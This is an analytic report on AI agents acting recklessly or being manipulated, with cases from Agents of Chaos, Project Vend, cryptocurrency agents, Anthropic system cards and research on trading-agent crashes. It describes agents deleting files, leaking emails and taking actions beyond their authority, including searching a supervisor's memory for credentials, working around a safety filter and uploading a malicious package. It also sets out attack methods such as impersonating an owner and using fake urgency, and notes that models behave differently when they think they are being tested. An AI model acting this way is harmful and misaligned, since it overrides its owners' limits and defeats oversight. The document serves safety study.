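The researchers blame a lack of common sense. In their view, Ash did not foresee that the reset would also affect its owner, and it could have told the researcher to change her password instead. This explains part of the case, but Ash never consulted its owner even though it called the option nuclear and hesitated twice, which suggests it had some information about how drastic the step was.

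### Guilt, urgency and a borrowed name

Ash also gave way to a complaint that was largely justified. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected this and each later offer as too little, so Ash kept making larger ones. It deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. It showed him a record of what it had removed, but refused to show him its whole main memory file. It first offered to delete that file entirely, then refused.

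This went on for more than an hour, until the owner told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. The researchers suspect that training models to respond helpfully to distress makes them vulnerable to this kind of pressure, though they did not test this. Such pressure would be hard to filter out, because the original complaint was true and the first remedy was reasonable.

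Urgency also led agents to disclose private information. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out, accused it of breaching privacy, and asked for a table of recent emails so that he could search faster. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of messages that had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. When Jarvis was given a similar story about a deadline, it refused to reveal a Social Security number but sent the whole email that contained it. Disclosures like these are irreversible, even though they involve no gamble.

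Impersonation was the most damaging approach. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash refused to cooperate in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It then followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and to give the impostor administrative access.

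After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to report a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts within minutes. An outsider had added a list of banned members to the editable rules described earlier. Ash enforced the list and removed real researchers from the server.

### Whom the agents obeyed

*Agents of Chaos* concludes that the agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". They had a named owner, but no reliable way to check who was writing or to decide whose interests came first. They carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers, including ones that did not benefit the owner. One such request led two agents to reply to each other for at least nine days.

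The agents were much better at refusing requests that resembled well-known attacks. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands and claims of special authority. A request to forge the sender of an email also failed, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away the contents of its owner's emails, refused to edit the stored messages to "correct" a bank account number. The agents seem to have judged requests more by how they looked than by whether the requester had the right to make them, which favours an attacker who can make a harmful request look routine.

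The agents Doug and Mira resisted one impersonation attempt, but their reasoning was weak. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the story, and they checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, although both relied on that same account.

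Most of the serious failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. The study does not compare Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same approaches, so this does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 was safer. Mira also complied with a file-moving request that Doug had refused. After Doug warned it about the pattern, Mira said it would stop.

### Discounts from a shop run by Claude

Strangers can do similar damage as ordinary customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees persuaded it to give out many discount codes and some free items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting a staff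 discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Persuasion was only part of the problem. The shop's value fell most after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, having quoted prices without doing any research. It also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, an easy profit that an agent with an unusual appetite for risk would hardly pass up. Anthropic suggests that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant requests. That fits the discounts better than an appetite for risk does, although it does not explain the missed sale.

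Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). A supervisor agent called Seymour Cash now set sales targets for Claudius, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After this change, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved.

These figures make the supervisor look more effective than it was. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price in both cases. Discounts would have fallen anyway, because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its supervisor. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the supervisor was probably about as easily swayed by friendly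 requests.

Procedures helped more. Anthropic's staff told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. They also always showed it the cost of each item and let it collect payment before ordering. These changes gave Claudius facts to weigh against customers' pleas, and its prices tended to rise.

### False votes and a bet on onions

Made-up votes could still change who was in charge. When Claudius held a vote to name its supervisor, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of staff, had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic's team had to step in and restore Seymour Cash.

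Another employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in price:

shop's gain or loss = 400 × ($0.65 − January price per pound)

The shop would receive $60 if onions cost $0.50 a pound in January and pay $60 if they cost $0.80. These were the low and high ends of one supplier's current price range, but the January price could be higher. The shop could gain at most $260, because the price couldn't fall below zero, and its possible loss had no upper limit.

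The plan was a real bet on the price of onions, and the supervisor proposed neither a cap on losses nor a fee for taking the risk. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan because it was illegal, so the cancellation is not evidence that either agent had noticed the uneven risk.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

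Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the experiment began in mid-November 2025. The account jokingly lists Claudius's experience as three weeks running a business that is "now bankrupt".

FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper on one successful approach. Rob Barry, its director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had broken a clearly fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. Even if the rule had been real, making the goods free would not have addressed a breach of privacy. As with Ash, the agent responded to an accusation of wrongdoing by conceding far more than the supposed offence required.

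*This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* reports that other journalists converted the machine to communism, after which it gave away a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* adds that they had talked Claudius into buying the console for "marketing purposes", and that it gave away nearly all its stock within days.

The newspaper's headline, recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, but Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says the shop finished more than $1,000 in the red. The customers had been invited to cause trouble and had little reason to hold back. A normal shop would have fewer customers like these, but a dishonest customer of a larger business would have more to gain.

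### An intruder at the owner's controls

Persuasion seems to have played no part in the first of two larger cryptocurrency losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* reports that an attacker allegedly entered the secure dashboard of AIXBT, an automated cryptocurrency agent, at 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then transferred 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200 at the time.

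The database describes the incident as alleged, but the reported sequence suggests that access control failed. An owner gives an agent orders through a dashboard, so orders entered there appear to come from the owner. The attacker did not need to invent an emergency or make the agent bolder. Training the agent to resist strangers would probably have helped little, since it had no obvious sign that a stranger was writing. A separate approval for large payments might have stopped the transfer, unless the intruder could also grant it from the dashboard.

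### A beggar and 52 million tokens

The second loss occurred in February 2026. Lobstar Wilde was an OpenClaw agent with its own account on the social network X and a wallet containing $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL). Strangers had created a token in its name and given the agent 5% of the supply. A user then asked it for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its holdings of that token.

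Its owner, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains what happened in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to someone who begged online, and mocked that person in public. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important information, but a crash does not trigger this step.

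Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its old habit of giving tokens away but did not learn that it already owned about 52 million of them. When the request came, it bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million for the tokens it had just bought and sent them.

The loss was so large because the agent had lost its memory and misread its balance. The tetanus story only helped determine who received the money, and even without the error the agent would have given the man about $300. At Pash's valuation of $450,000, it sent about 1,500 times what it intended. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the mistake, as would a rough check of how many tokens $300 could buy.

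The headline value also overstates what the tokens could have sold for. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the transfer at about $441,000, but reports that the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The publicity then raised the token's price and earned the agent trading fees, and some traders wondered whether the accident was a stunt. Pash had an interest in the attention, which calls for some caution about his account. Still, public transaction records confirm the transfer, and his account explains why the agent sent exactly what it held.

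### Misplaced obedience and appetite for risk

The table sorts the main cases by the routes described in the first section. Some cases don't fit neatly into any route, because an agent can obey the wrong person without believing anything false.

| Case | What moved the agent | Route | Evidence of a greater appetite for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash resets its email | A stranger's repeated requests | None; it accepted a stranger's approval | None |
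| Ash agrees to leave the server | Guilt over a real mistake | Changed aim | None |
| Ash deletes its files | The owner's display name | False permission | None |
| Claudius installs a new chief executive | A claim about votes | False facts | None |
| Claudius cuts prices to zero | An invented company rule | False facts, used as an order | None |
| Claudius turns communist | Arguments about its purpose | Changed aim | None |
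| Seymour Cash offers the onion contract | A friendly business proposal | None; it misjudged the deal | Weak |
| AIXBT sends 55.5 ETH | Orders from the owner's dashboard | False permission | None |
| Lobstar Wilde sends all its tokens | Its own misread balance | A false belief that nobody planted | None |

An agent that gives away stock or money takes an almost certain loss, usually with no possible gain, so the behavior is poor evidence that the agent has become more willing to gamble. It can still be reckless, because an agent told to run a shop for profit has an obvious limit on how much it may give away. Similarly, an agent that looks after its owner's email should not disable it for a stranger.

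The test in the previous section is whether the owner would have accepted an action if the agent's beliefs had been true. By that test, Lobstar Wilde only made an error, because Pash was happy for it to give away $300. Ash's email reset fails the test because Ash knew that the person asking was not its owner. AIXBT's transfer passes if the agent believed the orders were genuine, even though its owner lost far more than Ash's did.

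Claudius's handling of the PlayStation looks more like agreement with whoever was talking than a calculated gamble. A shop may lose money on discounts and free samples now to win customers later, and Claudius bought the console for marketing, so the purchase could count as a risky investment of this kind. But none of the accounts describes Claudius estimating how much business the console would bring in, and it then gave the console away along with nearly everything else.

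The onion contract is the only case in which an agent moved towards a bet with a wide range of possible results, and nobody had asked it to be bold. The readiness to please that led it to give discounts could also have led it to offer the contract. A customer who understood the odds better than the agent could have used the contract to expose the shop to a large risk.

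## How developers measure and train against reckless actions

Most owners of agents use a model that another company trained, so they can change only its instructions and surroundings. The company that trains the model can also try to make it less reckless before anyone deploys it. Anthropic describes these efforts in its system cards, which are reports on the abilities and safety of its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026, describes reckless actions as the main new concern about the model.

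### Ending one job by ending them all

Anthropic calls a model reckless when it appears to ignore a stated or common-sense safety limit. The company uses the word loosely and doesn't mean to imply anything about how the model weighs risks. Unlike the definition in the first section, this one leaves out the owner's risk tolerance, so it applies better to an agent that deletes files than to one that makes oversized bets.

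In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop an evaluation, a test job on a server, because it no longer produced useful results. The model's method also stopped all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

Another incident resembles the start of the PocketOS accident. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials for signing. When it reported this, the user replied impatiently that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A single case can't show that the user's impatience caused the search.

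Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. It considers the model both its best-behaved up to that point and probably the one with the greatest risk from misbehaviour. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder tasks, wider access and less supervision. For example, if a new model acts recklessly a tenth as often per task, but people give it five times as many tasks and each mistake does four times the damage, the total damage doubles.

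### A hard task with nobody to ask

Anthropic built two tests for this behaviour. In the first, the agent starts partway through a task and is asked to finish it. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and no human is available to guide the agent. The agent can take a destructive step that nobody has authorised. Another model simulates the computer's response to each command, so the agent can't damage anything real.

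The agent can fail in two ways. A run counts as destructive if, for example, the agent disrupts other users or services. It counts as ineffective if the agent refuses before establishing that there is no safe way forward, or gives up at the first difficulty. An agent that investigates properly, finds no safe solution and stops does not fail. This makes the test fairer than *PropensityBench*, where an agent that gave up only received more pressure. Counting ineffective runs prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything.

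Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%. Anthropic describes both rates as a significant improvement over all its previous models.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page that summarises the card, presents this as a fall in the failure rate from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.8%. The 0.8% is correct only as the sum of both kinds of failure. If the older figures are sums too, part of the fall may come from models giving up less often. The card compares the older models in a chart but doesn't state their rates in the text. The comparison with Opus 4.5 also leaves out a model, because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model immediately before Mythos Preview.

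Anthropic designed every scenario behind the 0.3% rate to tempt the model into destroying something. Most real work contains no such temptation, so the rate in ordinary tasks could be lower. But the simulated computer may have looked artificial, which could have made the model more careful than it would be on a real one.

### Restarting real sessions

The second test starts from real work. Anthropic found internal Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files, stopping jobs or forcibly overwriting a project's Git history. It then ran the following steps:

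1. Cut the record of each session just before the destructive action.
2. Give the shortened record to each model as though the model had written it.
3. Let the model choose one next action.
4. Have another model judge whether that action is clearly destructive, borderline or safe.

This method, called resampling, draws a new action from the same situation. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6. All the destructive rates were below 50%, even though every original session had continued with a destructive step. The same model can therefore act safely one time and destructively another in the same situation, so one safe action is weak evidence that an agent will act safely next time.

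The gap between the models depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. One reason may be that a model behaves differently when it continues work in another model's style. Selection also matters, because sessions chosen for a model's misbehavior include some where it misbehaved by chance, and another model tested on them may not. This puts the model that produced the sessions at a disadvantage. Mythos Preview did better even on sessions from its own versions, which makes the result more convincing, but some of those sessions came from earlier versions, so the final version may not have faced the full disadvantage.

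Resampling also measures only part of what an owner wants to know:

rate in ordinary work = share of sessions that reach a dangerous point × chance of a destructive step at that point

The test estimates only how often a model acts destructively once it reaches a dangerous point. If a model does so 30% of the time but reaches such a point in only 1 of every 1,000 sessions, it does damage in 0.03% of sessions. A model that gets harder tasks and more access may reach dangerous points more often. The test also samples only one action, so it would count a model as safe if the model first checked a folder and then wrongly deleted it.

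### From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2

The 0.3% can't be compared directly with results in Anthropic's later cards, because the tests differ from card to card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer than with Opus 4.7. Its targeted tests include one for overeager behaviour when using a computer's graphical interface, but none is listed under destructive actions.

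Anthropic released its next model in June in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model, but the *System Card* (2026) for both reports that its overall behaviour was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. It still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning behaviour of this general kind. In September, the card for Fable 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings concern catastrophic harm, so they could stay the same even if a model became more or less likely to take smaller reckless actions, such as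 deleting a database.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists impossible tasks, escapes from restricted environments, and the publication of harmful content in public software registries among the card's topics. The last of these matches one of the year's incidents, described below. Adding such tests makes the cards more relevant to real failures but harder to compare with earlier ones.

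### What training removed and what it taught

Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times in response to reckless behaviour. All the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of the most effective changes. The company believes the final version is greatly improved, but says it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. A comparison of earlier and later versions suggests that training helped, though it can't show how much each change contributed.

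Training can also cause the problem. A model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant and rewards it for completing tasks. Anthropic took sessions with misbehaviour and resampled them with the versions of the model from before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most after post-training, while destructive actions fell modestly. The sessions came from post-trained models that had misbehaved, which could exaggerate the increases. The fall in destructive actions is more credible because it appeared despite this bias.

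The researchers sometimes traced bad behaviour to particular training examples by searching the data for the same phrases or commands. In one training task, the model was supposed to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, which solved the task. Rewarding that solution could teach a model to work around a missing tool, even though a real owner might have withheld the tool on purpose. Fixing such tasks may reduce recklessness even without new training in caution.

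In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, reasoning before acting also made destructive actions less likely. Anthropic then changed the model's activations directly, as Lee and colleagues did with the gambling models. Adding patterns associated with peaceful or relaxed emotions reduced this reasoning and increased destructive actions. Patterns associated with frustration, paranoia, or a cautious, analytical or perfectionist character increased reasoning and reduced destructive actions.

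The result gives some reason to suspect that an easygoing persona could make an agent careless. But editing activations is a stronger and more precise intervention than writing a persona. Anthropic would need to repeat the test with a different character description in the prompt to find out whether text alone has this effect.

### Signals of a broken rule

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. These results suggest that training can fail for reasons other than the model not recognising that an action is dangerous.

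The Mythos Preview card describes how researchers reach such conclusions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate patterns called features. They name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most. During the search for signing credentials, a feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected other programs' data and grew stronger as the model searched their memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying another method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the signs of danger.

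The word "aware" may suggest more than these signals establish. In another session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a setting that skips permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right, then wrote a script with a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for breaking policy and for secrecy became active. But a second tool, which translates activations into sentences, indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The features showed that the model registered a way around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

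Such features can affect behaviour. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code during the credential search, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and worked by ordinary means. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more likely and only a large one prevented it. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal makes the model consider the forbidden action, while a strong one also makes it refuse. If so, training a model to notice danger slightly more often could make it misbehave more.

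### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between judging and acting in three open-weight models from 2025. They gave each model a simulated workspace with a task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version of a scenario, the model had to label a proposed action ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it had to choose its next action from a list that included the proposed one. In the important cases, the tool would work but the stated policy forbade its use, for example because the recipient of some data was not authorized to see it. All three models sometimes correctly labeled an action BLOCK but still preferred it when choosing their next action.

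One explanation is that the model stops representing the danger when it moves from judging actions to choosing one. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden actions from the model's activations during judgement, then applied it unchanged to activations during the choice of action. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random forbidden case above a random permitted one, so guessing would give 0.5. Much of the information about danger was still present, as the classifier scored 0.875 for Qwen3-32B, 0.840 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.756 for Mistral Small 3.2 at each model's best layer.

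The researchers then tested whether the activity behind the judgement also controlled the choice. They measured the judgement as

log(probability of ALLOW) − log(probability of BLOCK)

and found the direction in the activations that lowers this number most, which pushes the model towards BLOCK. They found a second direction in a similar way for the choice, one that makes the forbidden action less attractive than the alternatives. At equal strength on 60 new scenarios, the judgement direction changed the choice by only 1.0–3.6% as much as the action direction did.

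In another experiment, the model wrote BLOCK before choosing its action in the same conversation. The table shows the average effects, where positive numbers mean a shift towards safety.

| Model | Effect of judgement direction on judgement | Effect of judgement direction on later choice | Effect of action direction on later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.17 | 0.0009 | 0.0435 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.2118 |
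| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.0944 |

Strengthening the internal judgement had no more effect on the choice than a random change of the same size. Chen and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to recognise danger, or to criticise its own plans, may not be enough to make it act safely. This could help explain why GPT-4o kept breaking rules after reviewing its own plan in Jiang and Tang's experiments, though Chen and colleagues did not study GPT-4o.

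However, the experiment doesn't show that judgements are useless, because the model had already written BLOCK in every condition and the intervention could only make it more certain of that verdict. When the researchers let the written verdict change in Mistral, the model's preferred action shifted strongly. At least in that model, a different verdict mattered much more than the strength of the activity behind it.

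The effects on choices were also fairly small, even for the action direction. Since the scores are logarithms, a shift of 0.0435 lowers the forbidden action's score relative to the alternatives by about 4%, and a shift of 0.2118 by about 19%. The researchers scored a fixed list of actions rather than letting an agent work through a long task. Their models are much weaker than Mythos 5, where amplifying a danger signal may work better, as it sometimes did in Mythos Preview.

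The difference matters for training because a developer can reward correct answers about safety without changing what the model does. Rewarding safe actions in realistic tasks addresses the behaviour more directly. An owner can also have ordinary software read the model's verdict and refuse to run any action labelled BLOCK. That would work even if the model's judgement didn't influence its choices, as long as the judgement was right.

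### What the tests leave out

The destructive-action test includes a deadline and an absent supervisor, but it doesn't raise the pressure step by step. Earlier misconduct in the same session may matter too. In outside testing that Anthropic reports, researchers gave Mythos Preview a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. A model that rarely takes a first reckless step could still be dangerous if an attacker, or a false entry in its history, makes it appear to have taken one.

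Anthropic's two tests classify an action as destructive or not. This works for deleting a database, but the tests don't measure how much money an agent stakes, so they can't distinguish a trade of 10% of an account from one of 90%. They also don't vary the agent's persona. There is some evidence that an agent's goals affect how it acts. Early versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Andon Labs told them to care only about a given goal in a competitive setting.

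Anthropic acknowledges that its regular automated tests also had trouble imitating long sessions on real networks, and that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. The UK's AI Security Institute later asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate can't be compared with the 0.3% for Mythos Preview, because the model, task and safeguards were all different, but it does show that a low rate in one simulated setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

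Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Mythos Preview showed internal or written signs that it thought it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns in Anthropic's automated tests, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. These signs were especially common in high-stakes scenarios that gave the agent great freedom, which are the conditions a test of recklessness needs.

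Evaluation awareness appears to be a growing problem. Citing Anthropic's figures, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic did try suppressing the internal signs of this awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

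A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects a grade, which would make the measured rates of reckless actions too low, or it might take harmful steps because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't fully explain what it did.

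### Better against injection, worse against recklessness

Training against prompt injection teaches a model whose instructions to follow, while training against recklessness teaches it how to carry out legitimate instructions, such as the researcher's request to stop one evaluation. There is little reason to expect either kind of training to teach what the other does, and Anthropic's results suggest that a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

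Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.7, but it was somewhat less robust in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. Anthropic says its separate safeguards closed that gap in practice. Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but it behaved slightly worse in general than Mythos Preview.

A model's resistance to outsiders also varies with the kind of attack. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection test. But in the coding and computer-use tests, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared.

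These results cover only a few releases from one company, which also designs most of the tests, so they don't establish a trade-off between the two kinds of safety. They are consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that benchmarks for planted instructions rank models differently from benchmarks for incentive pressure. A company that advertises a record score against prompt injection has not shown that its agent, when asked to stop one job, will stop only that job.

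## Loss limits and trading halts outside the model

Training can make reckless actions rarer, but it can't guarantee that a model will never take one. An owner can add an external limit, a rule that is enforced by ordinary software outside the model and that the model cannot waive. The usual kinds for trading agents are a position limit, which caps how much of an asset the account may hold; a stop-loss, which sells a holding once its price falls to a set level; and a halt, which blocks new orders. Trading firms have used all three for years, but researchers who design trading agents have mostly left them out.

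### Fifteen designs without an automatic halt

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 trading agents published by researchers since 2023. None of the agents' papers described a trading halt that works without waiting for the model. One of the 15 is *TradingAgents*, the design behind the simulated trading firm described earlier. Its risk agents can override a dangerous trade, but only after discussing it. Even in its fastest configuration, the system took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

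Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a stop-loss, position limit or loss cap outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code has neither. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes in its report.

The missing limits are less alarming because none of the seven programs can send an order to a broker, so a limit would have nothing to block yet. Anyone who connects one of the programs to a real account would have to notice that the limits are missing and add them. That could be many people, since *TradingAgents* has more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub.

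### Selling everything on one headline

To find out what the missing limits could cost, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models from 2026 trade. Each model managed 300 shares in one company, saw recent prices, and had to answer with a single order to buy, sell or hold. In half the cases it also saw an unsourced headline saying that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts.

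DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time the headline appeared, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded; DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the position was already losing money; and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if its position was already losing money.

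The researchers also tried hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a false press release cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when shown a version of that release with the company's name changed. Luna did better on a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It almost always held its shares, usually replying that the item needed confirmation.

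Some apparent caution came from recalling training data. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the White House tweet named Barack Obama, and in most of the other cases it identified the hoax. When the tweet said "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A model could not recall a new hoax in this way, because the hoax would not be in its training data.

As with the false bad news described earlier, these sales were mistakes that reduced the owner's exposure. They also complied with the 600-share position limit in the prompt. Such a sale may cost one owner very little, but it becomes expensive when many agents sell at once.

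### How the sales become a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share that is always worth $100. Simulated "value traders" buy whenever the price is lower, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of the gap. When others sell steadily, the price settles roughly where the value traders buy as fast as the others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80.

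Someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%.

In a group of 400 agents, each owns 300 shares, for the same total of 120,000. The agents follow the decisions measured for one of the models, and each decides once every four minutes, about as fast as *TradingAgents*. After the false headline, all their sales therefore arrive within about four minutes, at up to 500 shares per second. The formula gives a fall of about $6, but the simulated price fell by 9.6% on average.

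The size of the orders probably explains most of the difference. Each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, and each order moves the price more as the market becomes volatile. With 200 agents, the price fell by at least 5%, which Wang and Saxena count as a flash crash, in about nine out of ten runs. When each agent instead split its sale into four orders, no run with 200 agents had a flash crash. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whether or not the agents split their sales.

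The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had sold most of their owners' shares at least 5% below their true value. The owners ended 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. An attacker could profit by short selling before posting the headline.

### Selling into a falling price

Trading agents can also make a crash worse without a false headline. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. To imitate this, the researchers had an outside seller sell 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell by 9.2% when no agents were trading and by 17.3% with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions.

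The first fall left the agents with losses, and DeepSeek tends to sell when it is losing money and the price is dropping. Their sales pushed the price down further, which led more agents to sell. In one run, many of these orders arrived near the end of the outside selling and drove the price from about $91 to about $82. The agents' information was true, and nobody had changed their instructions.

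The 17.3% figure applies only to DeepSeek. Gemini's agents deepened the crash to 10.8%, and Luna's didn't affect it. But when Wang and Saxena divided the Luna agents among five short investor personas, the crash deepened to 12.7%, because the agents told to trade on momentum sold as the price fell.

### An exchange pause that came too late

American exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too quickly, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version for large stocks, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

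The false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The sales took place over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price and the permitted range moved down too. The 2010-sized crash triggered the pause about twice per run, and the pause made the crash less severe.

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work closer to the agent:

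- **Automatic freeze:** software blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- **Hard limits:** software caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, which is about $900 here. It uses the broker's prices, so false text cannot change the calculation.
- **Second source:** an agent may act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

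The table shows the average largest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Protection | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
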